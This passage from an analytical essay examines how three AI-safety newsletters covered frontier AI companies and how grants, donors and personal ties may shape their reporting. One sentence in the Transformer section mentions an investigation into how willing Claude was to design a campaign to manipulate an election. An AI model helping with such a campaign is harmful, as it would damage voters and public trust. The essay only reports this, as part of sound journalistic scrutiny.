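The companies had promised, for example, to reward outsiders for reporting flaws. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks the companies' safety work, told Bye that Google, Microsoft and Meta technically complied, although their programmes excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. He added that a programme excluding many of a model's problems "arguably complies with the commitment". Bye nevertheless listed OpenAI's programme among the failures because it excluded issues with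 the company's models. She could have explained the difference between excluding many such problems and excluding all of them.

Her firmest finding was that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself, which the commitments explicitly mentioned. Meta confirmed this, and said that it did test whether its models could carry out cyberattacks autonomously, which might be a precursor. Outsiders can easily mistake an unpublished test for a missing one. Grant Fergusson of the advocacy group EPIC told Bye that nobody outside the companies knew exactly what they were testing for. Meta's confirmation removed that doubt in its own case, but the article contains no such reply from Microsoft or OpenAI.

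Bye relied on Stein-Perlman for most of her assessments, and she gave examples instead of applying the same checklist to every company. Her findings reasonably support her description of the companies' record as "patchy", but readers can't use the article to rank them. She disclosed that her partner worked at Google DeepMind. Google receives only light criticism in the article, although she made the same criticism of Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's programmes for reporting flaws.

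### Staff departures as evidence

Reporters can also track what happens to the people responsible for keeping the promises. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years, and the company disbanded his team and moved its members to other departments. Richard Ngo, who worked on forecasting and governance there, resigned in November. Lovely's post on Brundage got 81 likes, the most of any post on his page of original reporting.

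Brundage and Ngo announced their own departures from OpenAI and gave reasons, so reporting the news took little investigation. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that he was leaving partly because of limits on what he could publish. Ngo wrote that it had become harder for him to trust that his work at OpenAI would benefit the world in the long term. These statements are good evidence of what two well-informed people thought, but neither describes a particular broken promise.

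The third case was harder to notice because it involved a staff change that OpenAI had not announced. On 14 April 2025 Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had led OpenAI's Preparedness team on catastrophic risks, wrote on LinkedIn that he had become "an intern" on a healthcare team three weeks earlier. Lovely reported the move in Obsolete the next day as breaking news. His headline was that a top catastrophic-risk official had stepped down "abruptly".

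Candela was clearly no longer head of Preparedness, because his own profile called him the former head. The headline is less reliable. Candela had not left OpenAI, and a spokesperson told Lovely that he had worked closely on the new version of the company's safety framework. The spokesperson also said that a committee led by Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, had been in charge of safety governance for two months. If so, OpenAI had begun the handover before Candela changed jobs. The strongest part of the story was that OpenAI had not told the public that he had moved or who was on the committee.

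A single departure can show that a post is empty or that the person responsible for a promise has changed, but it rarely shows why the person left. People also leave for money, new projects or a rival's offer. John Schulman, who had led OpenAI's alignment work, went to Anthropic and then within months to a start-up. Employees who stay because they are satisfied seldom publish a letter about it. A reporter who calls the departures an exodus, as Lovely did, should ideally compare them with turnover in the rest of the company.

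Lovely made one comparison that didn't require knowing anyone's motives. In May 2024 OpenAI put five senior employees on its safety and security committee, alongside Altman and other directors. Eleven months later, only two of the five still had the same or similar jobs. This is a good reason to ask who was now doing their work, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI's models were less safe. A former employee wrote to Lovely that "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it".

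OpenAI published its revised framework on the day of Lovely's article, shortly after he had asked for comment. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the company had dropped a promise to test versions of its models fine-tuned for risky subjects such as bioengineering. This retreat was much like Anthropic's, and Adler also described it as quiet. Lovely gave it one paragraph near the end of a long article, while Anthropic's got its own exclusive five weeks later, perhaps because OpenAI's framework had appeared only hours before the article.

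### The copyright suit

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety, and Anthropic is closer to the AI safety community than any other frontier AI company. Critical stories about Anthropic are a useful test of independence for newsletters whose writers and sources often belong to that community or sympathise with it.

In July 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled that authors could sue Anthropic as a class for downloading their books from pirate libraries. Edward Lee, a law professor who tracks AI copyright cases, said the company could face "business-ending liability". A week later, Obsolete's *Anthropic Faces Potentially “Business-Ending” Copyright Lawsuit* put the likely damages at over a billion dollars and the legal maximum in the hundreds of billions. Three days later, Fortune's *A copyright lawsuit over pirated books could result in ‘business-ending’ damages* (Nolan, 2025) used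 the same phrase and reported potential damages in the billions.

Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion before the trial. Lieff Cabraser, a law firm representing the authors, puts the payment at about $3,000 per work in *Copyright Claimholders’ Class Action Against Anthropic*, which implies roughly 500,000 works. US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringes, so a court could have awarded between $375 million and $75 billion for that many works.

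Lovely's lower figure was a good estimate. "Hundreds of billions" would have required a class covering well over a million works, far larger than the one Anthropic eventually paid. The settlement didn't end Anthropic's business, and by October 2026 the company was reportedly about to file for a stock market listing (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The cyberpocalypse is here — sort of*). This doesn't make the headline wrong, since Lovely wrote "potentially" and a company may pay $1.5 billion precisely because it fears a ruinous verdict.

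Lovely later added a note about the settlement to the top of the article. Another note there says only that he updated the piece "to add additional context and clarify some details". Unlike his note on the May exclusive, it doesn't specify what he changed, so readers can't tell whether he corrected an error.

### The leaked federal bill

Hashim's October 2026 criticism of Anthropic's leaked draft bill was harsher than either of Lovely's articles. He had three main objections:

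- **Auditors:** outside evaluators would have to assess the companies, but they could certify themselves and would not have to meet any standards.
- **Blocking a model:** the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would weigh the harm of a ban to the developer, its users and the public.
- **State law:** the bill would override state laws on frontier AI and prevent state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

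The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reported that the government could impose a ban only if it showed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

Hashim argued that the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model. He relied on Nathan Calvin, now at Encode, who said the bill had made him "viscerally angry". Calvin noted that the draft did not tell courts to consider the harm of failing to block a model. A court weighing harm to the public might consider it anyway, so his broader claim is a lawyer's prediction about a bill that has not passed. Hashim acknowledged that the draft was better than the rival FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and the automation of AI research. He had less support for calling the draft "clearly" the work of a company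 protecting itself from a hostile government, since he had no inside account.

Anthropic conceded part of the criticism. Hashim reported that its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the language on state law "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, also quoted Cimino's explanation that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted, and replied that lawmakers treat a circulated bill as what a company is asking for. General news outlets soon covered the dispute, including Semafor in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) and The Next Web in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

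In December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, writing on X that the company should not have presented the text as a finished bill and that its provisions on state law were too broad, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He denied that Anthropic had given up on strict regulation and said it would support mandatory testing and audits, employee-like access for evaluators, waiting periods to slow AI self-improvement, and powers to block unsafe models. He also said federal rules should mainly set a minimum that states could build on. Reporters can now compare the next bill Anthropic supports with a specific, dated list, whereas in October Hashim could compare the text mostly with the company's reputation and a rival bill.

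### Coverage of Anthropic and OpenAI compared

The table sorts posts from Obsolete's small archive by the company named in the title. The posts come from two lists on the site, the page of original reporting and the twelve latest posts as of the end of September 2026.

| Posts | OpenAI | Anthropic | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reporting, October 2024 to July 2025 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| All posts, October 2025 to September 2026 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

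That makes eleven titles on OpenAI and two on Anthropic. But five of the seven OpenAI titles in the first row are about the company's restructuring, and the other two are the posts on Brundage and Candela. Excluding the restructuring, Lovely published two pieces of original reporting on each company. The second row has four titles on OpenAI and none on Anthropic, though it includes opinion pieces and book promotion as well as reporting.

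Counting titles is crude because it misses criticism inside articles with general headlines and gives an exclusive the same weight as a link to a piece in TIME. The two lists also leave out August and September 2025 and any earlier posts that Lovely didn't label as original reporting.

The method works even less well for Transformer, because most of its weekly issues cover several companies under one title. In the issue of 23 October 2026, Hashim and colleagues listed three articles from that week. Two criticised Anthropic: the piece on the bill and Chris Stokel-Walker's investigation of how willing Claude was to design a campaign to manipulate an election. In the same issue, they reported that OpenAI had proposed amendments to strengthen California's SB 53. One can't generalise from the week of the leak, but a publication determined to protect Anthropic would not have produced that issue.

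An equal number of stories about each company wouldn't prove that the coverage was fair. Reporters had more to investigate at OpenAI, which was trying to end a charity's control over it and whose president funded a super PAC. Counting stories also can't establish whether funding or personal ties affected the choice of targets too, because the count leaves out stories that a newsletter could have pursued but didn't.

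## Paying for the reporting with grants and subscriptions

Philanthropic donors pay for much of this reporting. Many of their names are public, but the amounts each newsletter receives mostly aren't. Transformer and Model Republic share budgets with the nonprofits that publish them, and Lovely, a freelancer, doesn't have to publish accounts.

### Each newsletter's income

Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Coefficient Giving's money comes mostly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its funding has reached Transformer through the Tarbell Center. In its ethics policy, Transformer rules out paid op-eds and promises never to let a company pay for coverage. It is less firm about advertising and sponsorship, which it "currently does not accept". Transformer does buy advertising, and the duties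 in its April 2026 job posting for a head of audience included running its LinkedIn campaigns to attract subscribers.

Lovely pays for his newsletter, Obsolete, partly with a grant from JueYan Zhang through the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. The newsletter's about page discloses the grant but not its amount or what covers the remaining costs. Lovely has also been a reporter in residence at the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. He writes for other outlets, and Nation Books published his book.

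Model Republic depends on The Midas Project's donors. In late 2024, Johnston wrote in a fundraising appeal that The Midas Project had started that summer with less than $25,000. He was its only full-time employee, and it had about $50,000 in the bank and in pending grants, enough for roughly a year. Most of the money had come from individuals. The largest institutional grant was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Johnston had asked the fund for at least $150,000.

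Those figures are two years old, and the group has since taken on larger investigations, so its budget has presumably grown. Its more recent large donors are harder to identify. The Midas Project promises on a donation page to take no direct contributions from companies in the industries it monitors, and nothing from their leaders. Read literally, this rules out donations from OpenAI or Altman, but not from an ordinary employee or a foundation that owns shares in AI companies.

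Transformer is free to read. Obsolete's about page lists no price, and it is unknown how much, if anything, Lovely and The Midas Project earn from paying subscribers. Donations and grants are the only known sources of income common to all three newsletters.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported both the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism and The Midas Project. A directory entry for Tarbell also lists the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which supports Obsolete, as a 2024 donor. A change of priorities at either fund could therefore hurt more than one newsletter.

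### Tarbell's grants

Cillian Crosson founded Tarbell in 2022 after taking part in a charity incubator. Some of its early funding came through Training for Good, another nonprofit he had co-founded. Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good — Operating Costs and Tarbell Fellowship* records a $999,000 grant from Open Philanthropy for the fellowship and some of Training for Good's general costs.

Trace, a database of AI safety grants, has the fullest record of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism's income. It lists 17 grants from 2022 to 2026, worth $26 million altogether. Coefficient Giving gave $23.1 million, or 89%. Tallinn gave $2.1 million, including $807,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in September 2026. The other donors together gave less than $800,000.

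Most of this money seems to be recent. Open Philanthropy gave the Tarbell Center $816,000 in November 2024 and $2,888,000 in August 2025. If both are among the five grants that Trace attributes to Coefficient Giving, the other three total about $19.4 million. Most of that probably arrived after September 2025, because the center was still seeking $6.4 million that month for its 2026 expansion.

Trace's total is not exact. It includes $28,650 from six small donations that Tarbell received through Manifund, the funding platform that runs the database. Tarbell returned that sum, 0.1% of its recorded income, in September 2026 to protest Manifund's hiring of Caroline Ellison, who had pleaded guilty to fraud over the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Trace also omits several donors named in the directory entry, such as the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation. These errors are unlikely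 to change the main finding, that Tarbell depends heavily on one donor, Coefficient Giving. Returning that donor's money would presumably force Tarbell to close.

These sums are not Transformer's budget. In its 2025 appeal, Tarbell described four programmes:

- **Fellowships** give early-career journalists a stipend of up to $70,000 and nine months in a newsroom such as The Guardian's or Bloomberg's.
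- **Reporting grants** of $1,000 to $15,000 go to freelances, staff reporters and small teams.
- **Residencies** give senior writers time for longer work. Hashim held one in 2024, and it turned into his permanent job running Transformer.
- **Transformer** was to grow into a five-person team that published several times a week.

The appeal did not divide the $6.4 million among them. Coefficient Giving's $23 million went to Transformer's publisher, not specifically to Transformer.

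Tarbell's ambitions have grown along with its income. It hoped, on an older fundraising page, to support 1,000 high-quality stories at major outlets by 2029. By 2025 its target was 10,000 by 2030. Its 2025 fundraising appeal also proposed a $500,000 trial of grants to whole newsrooms, which by October 2026 had become a plan to give away at least $10 million by the end of 2027. Tani (2026) first reported the plan in Semafor, in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, and described Tarbell as close to the AI safety movement.

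The first two grants alone exceeded the budget for the trial. According to *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026), $250,000 went to a reporting team at the American public radio network NPR, and $480,000 to *Machine Gods*, a free twice-weekly show by Casey Newton of Platformer and Kevin Roose. Tarbell's priorities for the remaining money include investigations of frontier AI companies and of lobbying, which are also Transformer's main subjects. Transformer may soon have better-funded competitors supported by Tarbell, its former publisher.

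### Transformer's departure from Tarbell

On 23 October 2026 Hashim and colleagues told readers that Transformer was "spinning out" of Tarbell to become an independent organisation. They thanked Tarbell for incubating and publishing it, mentioned ambitious growth plans for 2027 and 2028, and asked foundations and philanthropies interested in supporting the work to get in touch. The announcement gave no reason for the move and named no funder for the new organisation.

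The departure will end one awkward overlap. Hashim was on Tarbell's leadership team, so he was helping to run an organisation that had just begun giving large grants to other newsrooms.

Moving to a new organisation won't necessarily make Transformer less dependent on Coefficient Giving, which could fund that organisation directly instead of through an intermediary. To judge how much has changed, readers would need to know the largest donor's share of the new budget and how many years of funding it has promised.

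Independence also brings costs that Tarbell used to cover. According to the April job advertisement, Tarbell paid 95% of American employees' premiums for health, dental and vision insurance, and staff had offices in London and San Francisco. Once separate, Transformer will have to arrange its own payroll, insurance, accounts and premises, which is a bigger burden for six people than for an organisation with several programmes.

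Hashim and colleagues appealed to foundations and did not ask readers to pay. Some arithmetic helps to explain why.

### How many subscribers it takes to pay one reporter

In April, Transformer advertised for a head of audience, offering American candidates $92,000 to $128,000. A reporter's salary might be different, but the middle of that range, $110,000, can serve as an example. Adding a quarter for payroll taxes, health insurance, a pension contribution and equipment brings the cost of employing someone to $137,500.

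If a subscription costs $100 a year, Substack keeps $10, and the card fee takes another $3.20 at a common American rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents. The newsletter keeps $86.80, so it needs 1,268 subscribers to pay the salary alone and 1,585 to pay the full cost.

| Assumed price | Left per subscriber each year | Subscribers for the $110,000 salary | Subscribers for the full $137,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
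| $5 a month | $48.66 | 2,261 | 2,826 |
| $10 a month | $100.92 | 1,090 | 1,363 |
| $100 a year | $86.80 | 1,268 | 1,585 |

Because the 30-cent charge applies to every payment, fees take 19% of a $5 monthly subscription, compared with 13% of a single annual payment of $100.

Transformer had 11,000 subscribers in April 2026, and about one in seven would have had to pay $100 a year to cover the cost of one reporter. If 5% had paid, the newsletter would have kept about $48,000, about half the low end of the salary range it advertised. Even with its target of 20,000 subscribers, it would have kept less than $87,000 if 5% had paid.

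Paying six newsroom staff $137,500 each would cost $825,000 a year. Covering that would take about 9,500 subscribers paying $100, or 86% of the April list. Transformer's real wage bill is probably somewhat lower, since most of its staff live in Britain, where the same job paid £62,000 to £78,000. But the estimate leaves out freelancers, lawyers and the LinkedIn campaigns.

Subscriptions look more plausible for a very small operation. In 2024 Johnston thought The Midas Project could hire a second full-time employee with as little as $30,000. About 350 subscribers paying $100 a year would cover that, though few experienced reporters would work for that salary. A writer like Lovely, with no staff and income from elsewhere, could treat subscriptions as a supplement.

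A newsletter could instead pay for the reporter by selling just 79 subscriptions at $2,000 a year. The most likely buyers of policy news at that price are companies, trade groups and lobbyists, and losing one would cost as much as losing 20 ordinary subscribers. A newsletter that investigates lobbying would then have a financial reason to keep lobbyists happy.

### What each source of income makes easy or hard

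Grants suit a publication whose most important readers may number only a few hundred. A congressional aide can read Transformer without asking the office to pay, and can forward it to a colleague. Hashim and colleagues say Transformer's subscribers include staff from across Congress, the executive branch and the frontier AI companies. The publication would lose many of these readers if it put everything behind a paywall.

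Free access also suits the stories these newsletters break. A subscriber might pay for an exclusive, but other outlets can report the same facts for free once it is out. Few people would pay $100 a year to read about American Resolve's tax returns, but someone has to spend days going through such documents. A grant can pay for that work even if the story attracts few readers.

A newsletter funded mainly by one donor can lose most of its money in a single decision. Subscribers cancel too, but seldom all at once, so a newsletter with 1,500 of them usually has time to notice and cut costs. Donors can reduce this risk by committing money for several years, which also makes it easier to hire someone for an investigation that may fail.

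Some donors dislike efforts to raise money from many sources. Marcus Abramovitch, who gave Tarbell $7,500 in 2025, wrote that he was "not a fan" of organisations trying hard to raise money outside Open Philanthropy, or of matching campaigns such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's offer to match up to $200,000. He thought they led charities in the same movement to compete wastefully for the same money. However, a publication with several large donors is more likely to survive losing one.

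Advertising and sponsorship would also keep Transformer free to read, and sponsors would pay well to reach the officials who read it. But the most likely sponsors are the companies and groups it covers, such as American Edge, which planned to sponsor Punchbowl. A newsletter that refuses this money needs another way to pay its staff.

Freelance work gives Lovely an editor, often a fact-checker and a much larger audience, none of which grant or subscription money would automatically provide. But the outlet decides whether to run the story, when and at what length. On Obsolete, he could report on OpenAI's letter to California's attorney general immediately, without first persuading an editor to take the story. His book probably paid for a longer stretch of research than any single article could, but it kept him from publishing on Obsolete for months.

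### Legal costs

A small publisher can lose money in a legal dispute even when its story is accurate. The publisher may have to hire a lawyer to answer a threatening letter, and a libel case can last for years. A super PAC with tens of millions of dollars or a company such as OpenAI can afford these costs far more easily than a newsletter can.

In an American libel case, a public figure generally has to prove that a statement was false and that the publisher knew this or recklessly disregarded the truth. In England, a publisher who relies on truth as a defence has to prove it. Transformer's editor works in London, so the English rule is a practical concern when it runs headlines such as *Lies and deception*. As its publisher, Tarbell would probably have shared the cost of defending a claim. The new organisation will need its own insurance and lawyers.

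Johnston wrote in 2024 that some institutions found The Midas Project hard to support because its work was so adversarial, which exposed them to "excess reputational and legal risk". Small individual donations therefore mattered more to the group. A newsletter like Model Republic may likewise struggle to find a large donor to help pay for its legal defence over the investigations most likely to provoke a lawsuit.

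A publisher can face legal costs without being accused of anything. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed The Midas Project while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit. Johnston said the company wanted to know, among other things, which journalists and former employees he had talked to about its restructuring. Answering or contesting such a demand takes a lawyer's time, and the demand may frighten off sources even if the publisher never names them.

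When Lovely writes a risky story for a magazine, the magazine's lawyers may check it before publication. On Obsolete, he has no such protection unless he arranges it himself. A writer in his position might reasonably offer the riskiest stories to a larger outlet, which would make the newsletter look more cautious than the writer is.

### Donors whose wealth depends on AI

Donors to these newsletters may be exposed to the same financial risk as the companies the newsletters cover. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the next wave of AI safety funding, as much as $40 billion a year, depended on two AI companies going public. Anthropic had listed its shares by late November.

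The existing funding may also be vulnerable. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz were both "pretty leveraged into AI", meaning that they would lose much of their wealth if AI companies lost their value. He asked several people who know the field how likely the leading companies were to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One replied that Claude had put it at 10% and that they would have guessed higher. These are guesses, and Chen did not have the donors' accounts. But Moskovitz and Tallinn together supply about 97% of Tarbell's recorded grants, so even a modest chance of a crash matters.

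Another of Chen's respondents suggested that the loss might not be so bad, because AI safety funding would be worth much less if AI had stalled. That may be true of some technical research, but it is less convincing for journalism, since a collapse would give reporters layoffs, lawsuits, bailouts and abandoned promises to investigate. Subscriptions would offer limited protection, because many of the people most likely to pay for AI news work in the industry and could lose their jobs in the same crash.

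## Ties to the AI safety community and how to judge them

The newsletters have several ties to the AI safety community (the researchers, advocates and donors who work to reduce large-scale risks from advanced AI). The most important is that Transformer's main donor, Coefficient Giving, also funds groups that want governments to regulate AI, so the same donor can fund both a policy proposal and journalism about it.

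### Donors, jobs, sources and beliefs

| Tie | Transformer | Obsolete | Model Republic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | Coefficient Giving and, through Tarbell, the Future of Life Institute and others | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Survival and Flourishing Fund, individuals |
| Main writer's position | Hashim used to run communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism | Lovely is a freelance journalist | Johnston runs an advocacy group |
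| Stated view of AI | It may pose large-scale risks to society | AI companies are racing to replace people, and someone should stop them | It should benefit everybody, not only the companies |
| Part in the disputes | Hashim's opinion essays | Lovely's book and commentary | The Midas Project campaigns against OpenAI |

Hashim's old job in communications matters because his task was to present effective altruism well, and he now edits a publication that reports on people in that movement. His other five staff members come mostly from ordinary newsrooms. The leaders of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism have more mixed backgrounds. On its fundraising page, the center introduced a partnerships director with more than twenty years at Bloomberg, and an operations director who had run the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and sat on the boards of two nonprofits, FAR AI and SecureBio.

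The newsletters also share sources, which their funding pages don't list. One is Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had worked for a sponsor of SB 1047. Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) reported that in October 2025 he accused OpenAI of using its legal fight with Elon Musk as a pretext for intimidating critics while California was debating SB 53. Six months later he forwarded Johnston the email that began the Acutus investigation, and in October 2026 Hashim relied on him for the criticism of Anthropic's draft bill. Calvin knows the subject well and both writers named him, but similar complaints in two newsletters may come from the same person.

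Many of these people also read the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where Tarbell has advertised jobs and readers comment on Obsolete's articles. They don't always agree, and one of the better objections to Lovely's article on Anthropic's safety commitments came from a forum reader.

Lovely's beliefs are the easiest to find, since the subtitle of his book ends with "and How to Stop It". On the about page of Obsolete, he writes that AI companies and the people running them "should be critically examined" as part of a wider effort to understand and govern the technology. Readers can allow for opinions stated this openly more easily than for donors, friendships and shared sources, which they have to learn about first.

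### What the newsletters promise

Transformer has the most detailed rules. The main one is an editorial firewall, a rule that funders neither choose, see in advance nor alter what it publishes. Transformer adds several others on its standards page:

- **Funders:** an article that reports on a funder, or interviews someone who works for one, must disclose the relationship.
- **Shares:** staff may not own or bet on shares in companies that Transformer covers, or own AI funds. They may own broad index funds.
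- **Partners:** a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not cover that company directly. The reporter may cover its competitors, with a disclosure.
- **Gifts:** staff turn down anything worth more than about $50 from companies and sources, and Transformer pays for its own travel.
- **Friends:** Transformer does not disclose friendships.

Readers can't observe whether the firewall works, but they can see that its weakest point is the editor's dual role. While Transformer was part of Tarbell, Hashim chose its stories and also helped to lead Tarbell, which depended on Coefficient Giving. He didn't need instructions from the donor to know what it cared about. Leaving Tarbell may make this conflict worse, because the editor of a six-person organisation may well be the one who asks donors for money.

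The disclosure rule covers Transformer's funders but not the other groups they support. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had funded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Transformer would disclose its tie to the institute because the institute also funds Tarbell. But Transformer could quote several other groups that agree with one another without having to tell readers that Coefficient Giving, its main donor, funds them all.

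The ban on shares can't apply to donors either. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a polemic against Tarbell, describes Dustin Moskovitz as a major shareholder in Anthropic. Transformer's standards page names Coefficient Giving but does not mention its donors' investments. Readers of an article about Anthropic would reasonably want to know about those investments, whichever way the article leans.

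The rule on partners is stricter than Transformer's earlier practice. When Lynette Bye reviewed the companies' White House promises in 2024, she assessed Google and disclosed that her partner worked at Google DeepMind. A staff reporter in her position could no longer do that. The conflict rules are looser for freelancers, who must tell their editor about possible conflicts but let the editor decide whether readers need to know. The lack of a disclosure on a freelance article is therefore only weak evidence that there was no conflict.

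The exemption for friendships is understandable, since reporters on a small beat get to know their sources and no editor could track every friendship. Oddly, though, it means a reporter must refuse an expensive dinner from a source but may write about a close friend without disclosing the friendship. Friendship and money also overlap in this community. On The Midas Project's donation page, a supporter raising money for the group wrote that a friend ran it.

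In Obsolete's two-sentence funding note, Lovely names the donor and the fund that passed along the money, and says that Obsolete "maintains complete editorial independence". He runs the publication alone, so this is a promise about his own conduct, with no editor to enforce it. The page has no rules on conflicts of interest involving shares, partners or friends.

Lovely's residency at the Omidyar Network appears in his biography but not in the funding note. The Omidyar Network (2024) announced that it and two other foundations had bought just under 50,000 Anthropic shares sold through FTX's bankruptcy. Lovely doesn't mention this purchase on the about page. The connection is remote, and any influence should have made him kinder to Anthropic, but he published two damaging stories about the company.

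Model Republic's readers learn much less about its funding. The Midas Project says on its donation page that it refuses money from AI companies or their leaders, but few readers of an article will look there. On the same page, it describes part of its work as countering "corporate propaganda", which makes its stance clear.

### Disclosure in practice

Transformer followed its disclosure rule in September 2025, days after last updating it. Senator Ted Cruz had introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for two-year exemptions from federal rules, renewable for up to eight more years. In *What Ted Cruz’s SANDBOX Act would actually do*, Hashim quoted Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, who said the bill would make any AI regulation that Congress passed "irrelevant". Immediately after the quotation, Hashim disclosed that the institute funded Transformer's publisher.

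The disclosure was good because it named the original donor and appeared where readers needed it. Hashim didn't simply adopt the institute's position. He praised the bill's provisions on risk assessment and transparency, and quoted Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, on how outdated rules could block useful products in healthcare and finance.

Hashim was gentle with Kleinman, though, writing that the claim was "perhaps overstating it" but "directionally correct". By his own account, a company would have to apply for each exemption, describe the risks and explain how it would reduce them. Congress's rules would still apply to every company without one. Kleinman was clearly exaggerating, and Hashim's "perhaps" was generous to someone whose employer helped pay for the newsletter.

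About a month later, Transformer omitted a disclosure it should have made. A digest item in *A deal not worth making* credited NBC News with finding that OpenAI had subpoenaed more of its critics than the public knew, but did not mention that Tarbell, Transformer's publisher, was paying the NBC reporter.

Transformer's rule, read strictly, did not require a disclosure, because the item neither reported on a funder nor included an interview with one. But later in the same issue, Transformer linked to an MIT Technology Review article about software that measures patients' pain, and disclosed that the article's author worked at Open Philanthropy. Readers had more reason to know about the NBC reporter, because they would have taken NBC for a newsroom entirely separate from Transformer, confirming a story about the treatment of AI safety advocates, when one organisation was supporting both.

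The omission looks like an oversight and doesn't cast doubt on the subpoenas. In the same item, Transformer reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer had defended them and another senior employee had said the one sent to Encode "doesn't seem great".

NBC had made a similar mistake. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reported that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about the source of the reporter's pay, not about the reporting. The article mentioned the Future of Life Institute, one of Tarbell's donors. NBC then added a disclosure without drawing attention to it. The Washington Examiner had written only that NBC "included" a disclosure, so its readers could have assumed it was there from the start.

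OpenAI was right about this, whatever its motives. A group in the story had helped fund the organisation that paid the story's author, and NBC should have told readers when it published. An experienced newsroom with its own editors missed the conflict until the subject of the story pointed it out. An article without a disclosure may therefore still have a conflict of interest, even at an outlet with good rules.

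### The case against donor-funded reporting

The critics' best argument is that donors can influence coverage without interfering in editorial decisions. Donors who think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it pay for coverage of its dangers and regulation, and some also fund the advocates whom the reporters quote. The donors give the money to an organisation that shares their interests, which chooses reporters who think the subject is important, and those reporters choose the stories. Even if everyone acts honestly, the public gets more journalism about the donors' concerns than newsrooms would have paid for themselves.

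Tarbell pays an average of more than $7,600 for each article it supports, and up to $20,000, by Dossier's account. Outside judges score the applications, but Tarbell's staff decide when the judges disagree. Dossier argues most forcefully that whoever decides which pitches get thousands of dollars and which get nothing has editorial power before anyone writes a word. This is correct, and a promise not to read drafts doesn't answer it.

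The Washington Examiner looked for signs of this power in what Tarbell's fellows wrote for other newsrooms. The 2025 group had 16 fellows, up from seven the year before, and safety and regulation were among the most frequent subjects of their articles. But the Examiner gave no figures and did not compare the fellows with other reporters covering AI. Its examples of stories that suited the donors included deepfakes, cheating, bigoted chatbots and the energy use of data centres, which reporters without grants also cover. The Examiner also offered another explanation, that negative headlines attract more readers.

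The Examiner's strongest evidence was that NBC announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after taking on a fellow whose salary Tarbell paid. If a newsroom loses reporters on other subjects while donors pay for one on AI, its coverage will shift towards AI, however fair the fellow is.

Dossier's account of the donors' motives is much weaker than that of the selection process. It calls their outlook a "degrowth" ideology, but the Examiner reported that Open Philanthropy gave $1 million to The Argument, a political magazine, for journalism on "abundance, progress, and economic growth". Dossier also claims that readers can't know a donor's money funded a story, after complaining that every supported article has a disclosure at the bottom. The claim is partly right, because the disclosure it quotes names Tarbell but not Moskovitz.

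Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, told Semafor that "Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments, or angles" and that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering it. His reply counters the accusation of interference, for which neither the Examiner nor Dossier produced any evidence, but it doesn't address how Tarbell chooses whom to fund. Tarbell says on its website that it selects fellows for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". But its judges might decide that someone who thinks AI risk is science fiction doesn't understand AI, so the test of understanding could also filter applicants by opinion.

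Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's director of communications, likewise told Tani that the donor has no part in coverage decisions. She described its belief that AI could bring both great benefits and unprecedented risks as common sense, shared by leaders across the political spectrum. Her description confirms that the donor has a view on the subject it pays journalists to cover, even if that view is widely shared. Bajekal used to be executive editor of Time, which has had four Tarbell fellows, another example of the close ties in this field.

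The fellows' work is a better defence than either statement. Tani found real scoops in it, along with some favourable stories about AI and some critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. The Examiner acknowledged that a fellow at the South China Morning Post had reported both a Chinese company's gains from AI and a study of the harm that flattering chatbots might do. Tani nevertheless advised editors to think twice about taking reporters paid by an organisation with an ideological position. He also disclosed that Semafor had taken a fellow itself and ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

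#### What carries over to the newsletters

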